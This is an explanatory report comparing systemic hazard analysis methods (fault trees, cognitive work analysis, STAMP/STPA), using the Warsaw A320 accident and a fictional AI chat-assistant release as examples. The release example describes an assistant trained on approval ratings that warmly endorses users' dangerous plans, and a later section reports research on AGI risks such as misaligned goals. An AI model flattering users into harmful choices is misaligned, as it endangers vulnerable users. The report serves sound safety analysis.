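# Systemic hazard analysis for AI: cognitive work analysis, STAMP, EAST and Net-HARMS compared

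## Safety as a property of the whole system

Systemic hazard analysis is a branch of safety engineering that looks for danger in how people, machines, organisations and rules interact. It can be used to identify what could go wrong or to explain an accident that has already happened. Older kinds of hazard analysis start from a part that fails, such as a valve that sticks, a sensor that dies or an operator who presses the wrong button. Leveson (2026) points out in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and date from a time when computers controlled few machines. Systemic methods don't assume that a part has to fail, because people may get hurt even when every part does what its specification requires.

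These methods describe a sociotechnical system, meaning people, organisations, rules and technology working together towards some purpose. The term dates from the 1950s at the Tavistock Institute in London, where Eric Trist and Fred Emery studied how miners' skills and team arrangements affected the output of coal mines. According to *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* (Waterson, Robertson and colleagues, 2015), a core belief of this school was that the right choices could improve productivity, workers' satisfaction and safety together. Safety became a focus later, and researchers applied these ideas to large accidents mainly from the 1990s, after the Chernobyl, Challenger and Zeebrugge ferry disasters.

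### A landing in Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 flew from Frankfurt to Warsaw with 64 passengers and six crew. A storm front was crossing the airport as the plane arrived. Earlier flights had reported wind shear, a sudden change of wind along the flight path, so the crew followed their manual and approached about 20 knots faster than normal. The tailwind was at least 18 knots, above the limit of 10. According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the right main wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left ones nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

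Those nine seconds mattered because a safety feature kept two of the aircraft's three means of slowing down from working. An airliner slows down with wheel brakes, thrust reversers on the engines, and ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Reversers that open in flight are dangerous, so the A320's automatic systems held them shut until the shock absorbers on both main legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The spoilers required either the same compression or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both sides. But the pilots had banked the aircraft against a crosswind, and the extra speed was still giving it lift, so neither condition was met for nine seconds. The pilots selected reverse thrust, but the reversers stayed shut, and the design gave the pilots no way to override the lock.

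When the left landing gear finally took the weight, 1,275 metres of wet runway remained. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres past it. The captain in command and one passenger died.

The commission found the aircraft serviceable, and the interlock worked as designed. But three of the main tyres had worn treads, which made it easier for the aircraft to slide on the water, and the tower's wind data were late. The commission named the crew's "incorrect decisions and actions" as the cause, with the aircraft's design and gaps in its manual as further influences. The crew could also have abandoned the landing and gone around. Still, no fault in the spoilers or reversers contributed to the delay, and both could have passed a mechanic's test that morning.

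Lecture slides from MIT (2009) have a name for this: a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident.

### What a component-failure method computes

Fault tree analysis is the best known of the older methods. The analyst puts an unwanted event at the top of a diagram and works down through AND and OR gates to failures of single parts. Under an AND gate, the probabilities multiply if the failures are independent. Under an OR gate, they roughly add if the probabilities are small.

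Take as the top event "neither spoilers nor reversers work just after touchdown". Suppose that each device breaks down on one landing in 10,000, independently of the other. (The numbers here are made up for the arithmetic and have nothing to do with real A320s.) The tree has one AND gate:

P(both break down) = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

That is one landing in a hundred million, which looks very safe. Now suppose that one landing in 100,000 is too light or too lopsided to satisfy the interlock for several seconds. Both devices then stay locked, in perfect working order. The full probability is:

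P(neither works) = 10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁵

The true probability is about a thousand times the fault tree's estimate. Making each device ten times more reliable, the usual remedy, cuts the fault tree's estimate a hundredfold, to 10⁻¹⁰, but lowers the true probability by only about 0.1 per cent.

A fault tree can include a box labelled "shock absorbers not compressed", and an engineer who foresees the light landing can draw that box and get the right answer. But the engineer has to foresee it unaided, because the procedure prompts for things that break, and a soft touchdown in a crosswind is not a breakage. Even an earlier accident does not guarantee that engineers will foresee the next one like it. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Tupolev that landed softly in Moscow in 2012, again in a crosswind. Its weight-on-wheels switches did not trip, the reversers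 stayed shut, and the pilots, who expected reverse thrust, applied high power and accelerated towards the end of the runway.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from the parts upwards. The analyst lists every component, every way it can fail, and the effect of each failure on the whole system. For the switch on a landing-gear leg, one row might read "stuck open: no reversers after landing" and another "stuck closed: reversers available in flight". At Warsaw the switch correctly registered that the leg carried too little weight. An FMEA has no row for this case because it lists only component failures.

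Leveson and Thomas trace the trouble to the habit of splitting a system into pieces and adding up the results. This is sound, they argue, only under certain assumptions:

- the components operate independently;
- each behaves the same on its own as it does inside the whole;
- there are no feedback loops or other indirect interactions;
- the analyst can study interactions two at a time and combine the results.

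The spoilers and reversers violated the first of these, since a single condition held back both. Probabilities also require failures to occur at random with some stable frequency. Bearing wear roughly meets this requirement. Software does not wear out, and Leveson argues that when it contributes to an accident, the reason is usually that it did what its developers specified, but they specified the wrong behaviour. Human error does not meet the requirement either, because an operator who misreads the situation is not making a random slip. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, extends the criticism to organisations, whose influence on risk is hard to represent as a failure event.

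Leveson developed a competing method and describes the older ones as a critic, but the arithmetic above holds regardless of who presents it. She does not claim that the older methods are useless. Component failures still kill people, and Leveson and Thomas accept that their assumptions were close enough to true for the electromechanical systems that engineers used to build.

### Losses, hazards and emergent properties

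Systems theorists call safety an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how parts interact and belongs to no single part. On this view, the danger at Warsaw lay in the relations between parts, not in the spoilers or the reversers. Whether "wait until both legs carry weight" is a safe rule depends on the wind, the length of the runway, the landing technique that airlines teach and the speed their manuals recommend.

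A loss is an outcome that the system's stakeholders regard as unacceptable. Death and injury are the obvious cases, but stakeholders may also count leaked data or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case outside conditions.

At Warsaw the loss was two lives and an aircraft. The hazard was an aircraft leaving the runway, and the outside condition was the embankment. On an open field the same overrun might have hurt nobody. Leveson and Thomas separate the terms this way to distinguish what designers can control from what they cannot. The operators of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. Brake failure is a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself, and an analyst who starts with it has already assumed that the accident will involve something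 breaking.

### Rasmussen's levels and the drift towards the boundary

The Warsaw report also describes several problems that arose far from the cockpit. Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 knots of extra speed in wind shear, but its landing tables gave no way to calculate the extra runway this would require. The official Polish aeronautical guide did not mention the embankment. The weather service sent the tower averaged winds, and sent them late. Each of these problems made a safe landing less likely, though none caused the accident in the way a snapped cable would.

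*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gave the standard account of safety as a property of the whole system. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who had spent decades on industrial safety at the Risø National Laboratory, divided the control of a dangerous process into levels: government, regulators and associations, the company, its management, its staff, and the work itself. Laws, regulations, company policies and plans pass down, and people at each level have to interpret them and add local detail. Reports, reviews and accident analyses pass back up. Safety depends on both, because even an excellent regulation achieves little if people at the higher levels don't learn what happens in the work.

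Outside pressures change the levels at different speeds. Technology at the working level changes fastest, followed by management structures and then legislation. Rasmussen cited an estimate that American regulators needed six to ten years to develop an adequate set of detailed rules. He also complained that each level had its own academic discipline, from law at the top to engineering at the bottom, so hardly anyone studied how the levels affected one another.

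The second half of Rasmussen's account describes how work practices change over time. It treats all the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company goes bankrupt; beyond the second, the workload is more than people will bear; beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Managers push away from the first boundary by asking for efficiency, and workers move away from the second by finding easier ways to do things. Both pressures push practice towards the third. People try small variations from day to day, which Rasmussen compares to the random jostling of gas molecules, and under these pressures the cheaper and easier variations survive. Practice therefore drifts towards the boundary of safe operation without anybody deciding to take a risk.

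This is a gloomier picture than the Tavistock one, where productivity and safety could rise together.

Layers of protection can hide the drift, because neglecting one defence has no visible effect while the others hold. How close one person is to causing an accident then depends on what people in other departments have already neglected. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Design decisions, extra equipment, overloaded lorries, excess passengers and a transfer to a different port had separately reduced the ship's stability or changed how it docked. The people responsible were each saving time or money within their own remit, and none of them could see the combined effect. Once a system is in this state, an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour is enough to set off an accident. Rasmussen thought that if that accident had not happened, another very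 likely would have later. He therefore distrusted verdicts of human error, also noting that investigators who look for a broken rule will find one because workers almost never follow rules to the letter.

Rasmussen considered three responses to this drift. A company can widen the safety margin, but people tend to adapt and use up the added margin. It can run safety campaigns, which counter the drift only while they continue. Or it can locate the boundary, make it visible to the people working near it, and let them practise coping there. He thought the third response was the most promising.

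Rasmussen supports the idea of drift with court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, which describe organisations drifting towards unsafe practices under cost pressure. Because these cases are all disasters, they don't show how many companies felt the same pressures and never had an accident. The diagram of the three boundaries also has no units. Drift is best treated as a description of a mechanism, which an investigator can use to decide where to look, and not as a forecast for any particular firm. The Warsaw report documents influences from several levels but no gradual drift.

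### The methods

Four methods for looking ahead build on these ideas, and their inventors disagree about what an analyst should draw first.

Cognitive work analysis (CWA) grew out of research by Rasmussen and his colleagues at Risø, and Kim Vicente set it out in a 1999 textbook. Analysts use it to ask what a system is for, and what its purposes, tools and rules leave people free to do.

Nancy Leveson published the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP) in 2004 and developed it further in a 2012 book. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. Analysts using STPA ask who or what should keep the system's behaviour within safe limits, and how that control could be inadequate.

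Neville Stanton, Guy Walker and colleagues developed Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) in Britain in the mid-2000s. Its early applications included military command and air traffic control. Its users draw tasks, actors and information as linked networks, and ask who needs to know what and when.

Net-HARMS (the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System) is the newest of the four methods. Clare Dallat, Paul Salmon and Natassia Goode published it in 2018. Its users ask what could go wrong in each task, and then what new risks this would create in connected tasks.

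Investigators of past accidents can use CAST, Leveson's companion to STPA, and AcciMap, Rasmussen's diagram of contributing causes arranged by his levels. Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) emphasizes how ordinary variation in several activities can combine to create danger.

### From aircraft to an AI release

The life cycle of an AI system begins with data collection, when developers gather the text or other material from which a model will learn. In training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs score better on a chosen measure, called the training signal. In evaluation, staff test the resulting candidate. Release makes it available to the public, and in monitoring the company watches it afterwards. Withdrawal takes a version out of service, often by restoring the previous one, which engineers call a rollback. Jill Crisman of the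 UL Digital Safety Research Institute gave a similar list of stages at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), running from data sets through training to release, oversight and the response to user feedback. Her list does not include withdrawal, which is one of the few remedies a company has for a bad version.

To make the methods easier to compare, this report applies them all to the same small fictional case, the release example. A company runs a chat assistant with a large public following and wants to replace it with an updated version. The case has six actors. The company's leadership sets goals and deadlines, a release manager decides whether an update goes out, and a training team and an evaluation team do the technical work. The other two are the assistant, whose replies affect what people do next, and its users.

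The work consists of five tasks. Each one supplies something to at least one other.

| Task | What it supplies, and to which task |
|---|---|
| T1 Set training signals | A candidate version, to T2 |
| T2 Evaluate the candidate | Weaknesses to correct, to T1; test results, to T3 |
| T3 Decide on release | The version now in public use, to T4 |
| T4 Monitor use | Users' ratings and complaints, to T1; signs of trouble, to T5 |
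| T5 Roll back | The reasons for the rollback, to T1 |

The links are T1→T2, T2→T1, T2→T3, T3→T4, T4→T1, T4→T5 and T5→T1. Every task lies on a loop that leads back to T1, so even before anyone has made a mistake, the example breaks the assumption of no feedback. What users reward this month affects how the assistant will behave next month, which in turn affects what users reward.

The loss in the example is harm to a user. The hazard is that the assistant, in public use, endorses users' dangerous beliefs or plans. For example, a user might say they plan to stop taking a prescribed medicine because they feel well, and the assistant might warmly encourage them. Most people who get this kind of reply will ignore it or ask a doctor, just as most aircraft that overrun a runway do not hit an embankment. The worst outside conditions are a user who is ill, alone and inclined to believe the assistant.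 The company cannot control those conditions, but it has some control over the replies.

This hazard can easily arise even when everyone does their job. Suppose the training team uses thumbs-up ratings as a training signal, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them. The evaluation team runs its agreed tests, which cover factual accuracy and forbidden topics, and the candidate model passes. The release manager, who has a deadline, sees the good results and approves the release. Monitoring then shows longer conversations and better ratings, which look like success.

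## Mapping purposes and limits with cognitive work analysis

Cognitive work analysis (CWA) grew out of research at Risø in the early 1960s, where Rasmussen's group learned to build extremely reliable equipment for nuclear reactors but found that accidents still happened. Naikar (2011) recounts in *Cognitive Work Analysis* that the group then reviewed 29 cases from the nuclear industry and 100 from air transport, and attributed about three quarters of them to human error. The people involved had faced situations that no designer had foreseen, so nobody could have given them a procedure. In nearly every case, though, they could have coped if they had known the state of the system.

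### Limits instead of procedures

Because of this finding, CWA analysts start from constraints, the limits people must respect for the system to work, rather than from a list of correct steps for a job. Some constraints come from the system's purposes. For example, a chat company might raise its ratings by letting the assistant praise every bad idea, but this would defeat the assistant's purpose. Other constraints come from physical resources. If a log has no place for a harm report, nobody can read one there. People can still do the job in many ways within these limits, and the analyst leaves the choice to them.

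Vicente's textbook calls cognitive work analysis a formative approach because it sets out how people could work. Normative methods set out how people should work, and descriptive methods record how they work now. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (*Ergonomics*, 2023) uses a study of ship navigation to show the limits of descriptive methods. Edwin Hutchins documented, step by step, how a team on a US Navy vessel worked out the ship's position. His record probably fits only the occasion he watched, since the team organised the same task very differently when the ship's gyrocompass failed. A description also depends on people's current tools, so a designer who bases a new tool on it may preserve habits that only the old tool required.

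The best experimental support for CWA comes from control-room displays. Designers use a CWA map of the system to decide what a display should show. Naikar reports controlled experiments in process control, medicine, aviation and other fields. Workers generally did better with these displays than with existing ones on complex or unusual tasks, and no worse on routine tasks. The advantage remained when both displays showed only text and numbers, so better graphics cannot be the whole explanation. She chose representative studies and did not attempt a full review. More importantly for safety analysis, the experiments measured how well people worked with a display, not whether an analyst with a CWA map finds more hazards than one without.

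### The five phases

| Phase | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Work domain analysis | Documents, interviews, observation | A map of purposes, values, functions, processes and objects |
| Control task analysis | The functions on the map, and the situations that recur | What needs doing in each situation, and what decisions this involves |
| Strategies analysis | Each control task | The different ways to do it |
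| Social organisation and cooperation analysis | The tasks and strategies, and criteria for sharing work | The possible divisions of work |
| Worker competencies analysis | The demands found in the other four phases | The abilities people and machines need |

The work domain is the lasting environment in which people act, including its social and cultural side. Analysts map it with an abstraction hierarchy, whose five levels run from purposes down to physical objects. The levels are based on studies of how people solve problems. In 1973 Rasmussen and a colleague asked six professional technicians to think aloud while they looked for faults in eight types of electronic instrument. They recorded 45 cases and analysed 30 in detail. These cases and later studies showed that people move back and forth between what a system is for and what it is made of. People also tend to think about the whole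 system when they consider purposes, and about small components when they consider physical parts. Some analysts therefore add a second axis, from whole to part, and call the result an abstraction-decomposition space.

Control task analysis covers what has to be done in recurring situations, which in the release example include the days before a release, ordinary public use and a suspected emergency. For each important decision, the analyst draws a decision ladder that runs from noticing that something needs attention, through assessing the situation and comparing options, to choosing a task and doing it. The steps need not be followed in order, and someone who recognises a familiar alarm may jump straight to the response. Some analysts write the ladder as a series of questions. For the release decision, these might be "How did the candidate do on the tests?", "What would it tell a user who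 is ill?" and "Could we release it to a small group first?" The analyst does not yet say who will answer them.

Strategies analysis covers the different ways each task can be done. The technicians in the 1973 study sometimes identified a fault at once from a familiar pattern of symptoms. They could also form a hypothesis, work out how the instrument would behave if the hypothesis were true, and compare that with its actual behaviour. They avoided this second strategy because it took so much mental effort, but an analyst still lists it because a new tool might reduce that effort enough to make it practical. The evaluation team in the release example could judge a candidate by running its agreed tests, by asking doctors to read a sample of conversations, or by comparing its replies with those of the previous version. If the team only runs the tests, a description of current work would omit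 the other two strategies.

Next, the analyst asks who could do the work. Naikar lists six criteria from the CWA literature:

- what each person or machine is competent to do;
- who has access to the information or the means to act;
- how much coordination an arrangement would need;
- how to share the workload;
- what safety and reliability require;
- what regulations and similar rules require.

In the release example, the release manager usually decides whether to roll back. The evaluation team could also make this decision if it had access to the stored versions, and that might be safer overnight. The analyst keeps both options in the analysis so that designers can support both.

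The fifth phase deals with abilities. Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of behaviour: skill-based, such as steering a car; rule-based, such as stopping at a red light; and knowledge-based, which means reasoning from an understanding of the situation, such as estimating how long an unfamiliar journey will take. A release manager can follow the rule "approve if all the tests pass", but suspecting that longer conversations and better ratings might be bad news requires reasoning about why people use the assistant. This affects what training the manager needs and what the manager's screen should show.

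Few projects cover every phase equally. Work domain analysis has received by far the most research, and an analyst needs only the abstraction hierarchy to use the broken-nodes technique.

### An abstraction hierarchy for the release example

| Level | What belongs there | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Why the system exists | Useful help for users; users' safety from harmful replies |
| Values and priorities | How to tell whether it achieves its purposes | Usefulness of replies; rate of harm |
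| Functions | What the system must be able to do, whatever equipment it uses | Influence over the assistant's behaviour; knowledge of a version's effects; control over which version is in use |
| Processes | What the objects can do | Recording users' reactions; scoring replies to test questions; storing and restoring versions |
| Objects | The physical and digital things available | User-rating log; test set; version archive |

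The links between neighbouring levels matter as much as the items:

- The rating log supports recording reactions, the test set supports scoring replies, and the version archive supports storing and restoring.
- Recorded reactions and test scores each support two functions, because the training team uses them to influence the assistant and the company uses them to learn about a version's effects. Storing and restoring supports control over which version is in use.
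- All three functions support both values.
- Usefulness of replies supports useful help, and a low rate of harm supports users' safety.

Reading a link upwards shows why the lower item is there. The company keeps a rating log to record users' reactions. It records them so that it can influence the assistant and know how a version affects people. It needs both functions to keep replies useful and harm rare, and it does that to help its users without hurting them.

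Reading downwards shows how the company achieves its purpose. It keeps users safe by keeping the rate of harm low, which requires being able to change the assistant's behaviour, know what the current version is doing, and replace it. The company learns what the version is doing from users' reactions and test scores, which depend on the log and the test set. If an item has no link upwards, either it is useless or the analyst has missed a purpose. If it has no link downwards, the company wants it but has no means of achieving it.

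The hierarchy in the table doesn't show when anything happens, so it would look the same whether or not a release was under way. The release manager needs the test scores before deciding, but that ordering belongs in control task analysis.

### Breaking a node

In the broken-nodes technique, the analyst supposes that one node, or item in the hierarchy, fails or works poorly. The analyst then follows the links upwards and asks what risk this creates at each level.

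The user-rating log ought to hold two kinds of record, namely whether a user liked a reply and whether the reply led to harm. Suppose that it holds only the first:

1. At the level of processes, the log still records users' reactions, but only their approval.
2. This affects two functions. The training team's influence over the assistant now pushes it towards replies that people like. The company's knowledge of the version's effects becomes one-sided, because a reply that pleased a user and then hurt them counts as a success.
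3. At the level of values, replies appear to become more useful as the ratings rise. The log gives no information about the rate of harm. The test set does not fill the gap, since none of the agreed tests checks whether the assistant endorses a user's dangerous plan.
4. At the top, the assistant may no longer be safe for some users, while the figures suggest that the company is serving its users better than before.

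The version archive still works, and the company could restore the old version in minutes. But nobody has a reason to do it.

Here one gap in a log weakens both the training and the monitoring that should catch bad training, much as one unmet condition in the Warsaw accident held back both the spoilers and the reversers. The hierarchy shows this shared dependence as two lines running upwards from the same process. A diagram that listed the two teams separately could easily hide it.

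The analyst should consider what happens if each item does only part of its job or does too much, as well as what happens if it is switched off. If the whole log vanished, somebody would notice within a day, but a log that works and leaves something out could stay in service for years. The links help the analyst find such gaps. The log supports knowledge of a version's effects, a function that supports both usefulness and the rate of harm, so the analyst can ask what the log would have to contain to serve each of them.

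Adding a button for reporting harm would help less than one might expect, because the user who stopped taking a medicine was pleased with the reply and may not connect it with falling ill weeks later. The company could also look for harm without relying on the harmed person to report it, by asking doctors to review a sample of conversations about health and by adding test questions in which a user describes a risky plan.

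So far the analysis has worked upwards from single items, as FMEA does, but an analyst can also introduce a failure at the upper levels. For example, the company's leadership, under pressure from a competitor, might stop treating the rate of harm as a priority. The log, the test set and the archive would all still work perfectly, but the staff would use them only to pursue approval.

The links show that a gap in the log can affect users' safety, but not how likely this is or how many people it would hurt. The hierarchy is so densely connected that almost every broken object eventually affects almost every purpose, so knowing that a failure affects safety is not very informative. An explanation of how it affects safety is more useful, because the company can use it to decide where to intervene.

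### An uncrewed combat aircraft run by AGI

Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, applied broken nodes to a system that doesn't exist. They imagined an uncrewed combat aircraft system based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do all the intellectual tasks that humans can. They used broken nodes on the work domain and, alongside it, the broken-links technique from EAST. The two analyses pointed to five main categories of risk:

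- sub-optimal performance risks, where the system does its job badly;
- goal alignment risks, where its goals differ from those that people intended;
- super-intelligence risks, which come from abilities beyond those of humans;
- over-control risks, where control goes too far;
- enfeeblement risks, where people lose abilities by depending on the machine.

Salmon and colleagues concluded that existing defence design processes could deal with most of the performance risks. Goal alignment and super-intelligence were different, because conventional safety management had never had to deal with them. *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (2022), an earlier conference paper on the broken-nodes part of this work, had similarly found that the most critical risks it identified came from goals pursued at the expense of the system's other values, not from poor performance. The same pattern appears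 on a small scale in the release example's log, where the training team raises approval but the rate of harm is no longer visible.

The 2024 study proposed three groups of controls, which the University of the Sunshine Coast describes on its project page *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*. Controls on developers are meant to ensure that they build safe systems. Controls inside the AGI include "common sense", morals, operating procedures and decision rules. Controls in the wider system include regulation, codes of practice, monitoring, maintenance and infrastructure.

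Some of these groups are closer to ready for use than others. Governments know how to write regulations and air forces know how to run maintenance schedules, even if the content would be new. "Morals" names a quality people would like an AGI to have, but an engineer given it as a safety requirement could not yet tell whether a particular aircraft met it. The project planned three years of work to design and test controls in each group.

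### Checking an analysis of something imaginary

If an analyst left the landing-gear interlock out of a hierarchy for the A320, a pilot or mechanic could point out the mistake. But nobody has flown or repaired an AGI combat aircraft, so analysts have to imagine both the system and how it fails, without incident reports to help them rule out implausible failures.

They may also find what they already expected. Writers on AI had worried about misaligned goals and superintelligence for years before 2024, so it isn't surprising that researchers who had read them found both in their aircraft. The three groups of controls also appear on UniSC's page, where the newest publication listed dates from December 2020, so the researchers had probably settled on the groups before they analysed the aircraft. If so, they used the analysis to fill in a scheme they already had.

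Salmon and colleagues accept that it is difficult to identify the risks of a system that does not yet exist. According to UniSC's page, they try anyway because research has to start early if people are to manage the risks while they design, introduce and operate such systems. If researchers waited for a working AGI aircraft, their analysis would come too late to influence its design.

Naikar gives a more general defence, based on her team's use of CWA to design the crew for an airborne early warning and control aircraft that Australia intended to buy. The aircraft was still a concept, with no prototype or simulator, and it was too advanced for existing aircraft to serve as a guide. The usual methods of team design require either watching the work or listing its steps in full, and neither was possible. The team could still work out the constraints, because a system has purposes and planned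 resources before anyone builds it. The air force adopted the crew design, and the analysis also led to changes in the aircraft's specifications, which cost nothing because the government had not yet signed a contract.

Naikar judged the analysis by whether it influenced the project and contributed something that standard techniques could not. She does not claim that this proves the crew design was good. Experts preferred the design to the alternatives they had considered, but the defence department still made plans in case it turned out to be unsuitable. Even after the aircraft entered service, it would have been hard to separate the effect of the crew design from that of the screens and controls.

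All this is a good reason to analyse a system before it exists, but it doesn't show that the analysis found the right risks. *Summoning the demon?* (2023) applies three methods to the same kind of imagined aircraft, but it comes from the same university, so its findings can't count as independent confirmation. The five categories are best treated as hypotheses. Analysts can test parts of them on existing systems, for example by checking whether the operators of today's uncrewed aircraft would notice if the software pursued one goal at the expense of another.

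The release example is easier to check, though the company is fictional, because chat assistants and rating systems exist. A company that read the analysis could see whether its own log has a place to record harm.

### Designing work that people and AI can reorganise

CWA can also help decide how people and AI should work together. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* criticises the usual models for considering one person, one machine and one task at a time. A common model has ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, and the designer picks a level for each task. In a field study of military transport planning, machine-generated schedules were usually out of date because circumstances and the commander's priorities kept changing. The planners did better when they could adjust the machine's assumptions and add their own options, an arrangement that no single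 level of automation describes well.

The article proposes CWA as a way of designing work that can reorganise itself. In the first three phases, the analyst doesn't specify whether a human or a machine will do each part of the work. In the fourth, the analyst sets out which people or machines could do each part, which leaves several arrangements possible. In the fifth, which the article renames "actor competencies analysis", the analyst considers the abilities of people and machines together. Designers then try to support all these arrangements, so that people and machines can switch between them as events require.

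The article illustrates this with a hypothetical ambulance service. One caller has a broken leg and another is having a heart attack. The machine sends the nearest first-aid crew to the broken leg and the nearest resuscitation crew to the heart attack. A dispatcher with a little time to think notices that the first-aid crew is closer to the heart attack and sends both ambulances there, so that the patient gets some help while the better-trained crew is on its way. In another case, a driver finds the road blocked and cuts across a golf course, and the machine works out a new route from there without a designer having foreseen the shortcut.

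Human teams already work like this. Researchers found that crews on American aircraft carriers had a strict formal chain of command and followed it during routine work. In complex operations, the crews shifted to a much flatter structure in which junior people made critical decisions without asking. Nobody planned the shift in advance or ordered it at the time.

This flexibility is a safety risk because it resembles the process that Rasmussen blamed for drift. In one study of firefighters, most interviewees reported breaking standard procedures to achieve the larger goal, which can save lives but can also take a team across the boundary of safe operation. The proposal relies on everyone respecting the system's basic constraints even when they depart from procedures. Experienced firefighters usually know what those constraints are, but it is much harder to know whether an AI system would recognise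 and respect them in an unfamiliar situation. Designers can use a CWA map to make the constraints explicit, but somebody still has to test whether the AI system stays within them.

According to the article, the use of CWA to design self-organising work between people and AI had "not yet been demonstrated" in 2023, although parts of CWA had helped to design flexible human teams and some kinds of automation. It was also unclear how to represent the properties of "intelligent" machines. Analysing a whole organisation takes far more work than analysing one person at one screen, but the article suggests that a coarser analysis might be enough. In earlier work on military aircraft crews, the final design seemed to depend more on a broad understanding of the work than on the details, although the details may have helped to produce that understanding.

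### Common mistakes and how to spot them

CWA is hard to learn and hard to do well. Naikar first wrote her guidelines for work domain analysis as a series of steps, and later replaced them with a set of questions to consider in any order, because experienced analysts keep returning to earlier decisions. A reviewer therefore can't just check that the analyst followed the steps, and has to look at the hierarchy itself. (Whether two competent analysts would draw the same one is a separate question.)

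Analysts are most often tempted to fill the hierarchy with tasks, such as "evaluate the candidate" and "decide on release", because they sound like functions and project plans are full of them. A reviewer can identify a task by asking whether the item can be finished. The evaluation team finishes evaluating a candidate, but the company always needs to know what its assistant does to people. The reviewer can also check the links. If a link reads more naturally as "and then" than as "in order to", the analyst has drawn a flow chart instead of a hierarchy.

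A related mistake is to confuse the work domain with the people who act in it. An entry such as "release manager" does not belong in the hierarchy. Nor should the analyst draw a separate hierarchy for each group of stakeholders, although Naikar found that nearly all researchers who modelled several groups had done so. One study of a nuclear control panel had separate models for the human factors designers, the structural engineers, the customer and others. Naikar prefers a model of a hospital that Rasmussen and his colleagues built around areas of concern, such as cure, care and administration. Nurses have a stake in all three, and doctors share their interest in care. If the hospital reassigns some of the head nurse's duties, the areas stay the same. A reviewer can check a hierarchy by imagining that the staff are reorganised. Any item that would disappear or change its name probably describes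 a person's job.

Automation also causes confusion, because some analysts read Vicente's definition of a work domain as excluding control systems altogether. Naikar argues that analysts can include the lasting properties of such a system but not its behaviour. For the chat assistant, the hierarchy may include the stored versions and the length of text they can take in, but not "agrees with the user", because the assistant does this only on some occasions. If the analyst listed it as a fixed property, the training team might not realise that they can change it.

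A typical mistake in the later phases is to list only the strategies people use now. If every entry in a strategies analysis matches the current staff manual, the analyst has only described current practice and lost the main advantage of a formative method.

When an analysis uses broken nodes, the reviewer should check that the analyst has broken some of the functions and values as well as the objects. Breaking only the objects is a mistake, because the resulting risks, such as a failed log, a lost test set or a corrupted archive, could have come from an FMEA. The analyst should also have considered objects that work as designed but leave out something the levels above them need.

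## Finding unsafe control with STAMP and STPA

STPA and CAST both start from the question of who should have stopped a bad release. An analyst can't answer it with an abstraction hierarchy, which leaves out people's jobs on purpose. CAST is STPA's counterpart for accidents that have already happened, and both are based on Leveson's accident model, STAMP.

### From chains of events to control

Investigators have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson objected that such chains depend too much on the investigator. One of her examples is an American Airlines Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to take the Rozo approach, named after a radio beacon, and later typed R into the flight computer. R was the code for a different beacon, Romeo, near Bogotá, and the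 aircraft turned towards mountains.

Nobody disputes these two events, but Leveson lists seven explanations of how the first led to the second:

- the captain entered the beacon without the usual check by the other pilot;
- the pilot did not check how the entry changed the flight path;
- the printed chart labelled Rozo with an R, but the computer did not;
- the computer gave no warning that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest;
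- the airline had not trained its crews to expect duplicate codes;
- the supplier of the charts and the database had not told airlines that the two differed;
- no worldwide standard covered such databases.

Each of these fully explains the link, so an investigator doesn't have to conclude "pilot error" from the evidence. The investigator also chooses where the chain starts. Leveson argues that people looking for someone to blame often stop tracing causes back once they find that person.

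Event chains also make it easy to treat each failure as separate. During the 1984 Bhopal disaster, all of the plant's defences failed, including the vent scrubber, flare tower, refrigeration and alarms. So many independent failures at once would have been very unlikely. Leveson's chapter in *An STPA Primer* (2013) traces them to a common source, financial pressure, which had led the company to cut maintenance, switch off the refrigeration and hire less qualified staff. An audit had noted many of the problems two years earlier.

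Leveson therefore looked for limits on the system's behaviour that nobody had enforced, rather than for the part that failed. STAMP treats the losses of the Challenger space shuttle and the Mars Polar Lander as inadequate control. A rubber seal in Challenger's booster failed, but in her account the larger problem was that the design then did not keep the hot gas in. No part of the Mars Polar Lander failed in this sense. The engineers knew that its leg sensors would give a false signal as the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements. The software took the signal for a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

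STAMP is hard to prove wrong, because an analyst can describe almost any accident as a limit that nobody enforced, whether a seal broke or the software worked correctly. It makes more sense to ask whether STAMP leads analysts to useful causes. It also still depends on the analyst's judgement. Leveson and Thomas (2018) call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", and the analyst has to choose its boundary and which losses count. In STPA, the analyst makes these choices at the start and writes them down, so other people can dispute them.

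### The three ideas in STAMP

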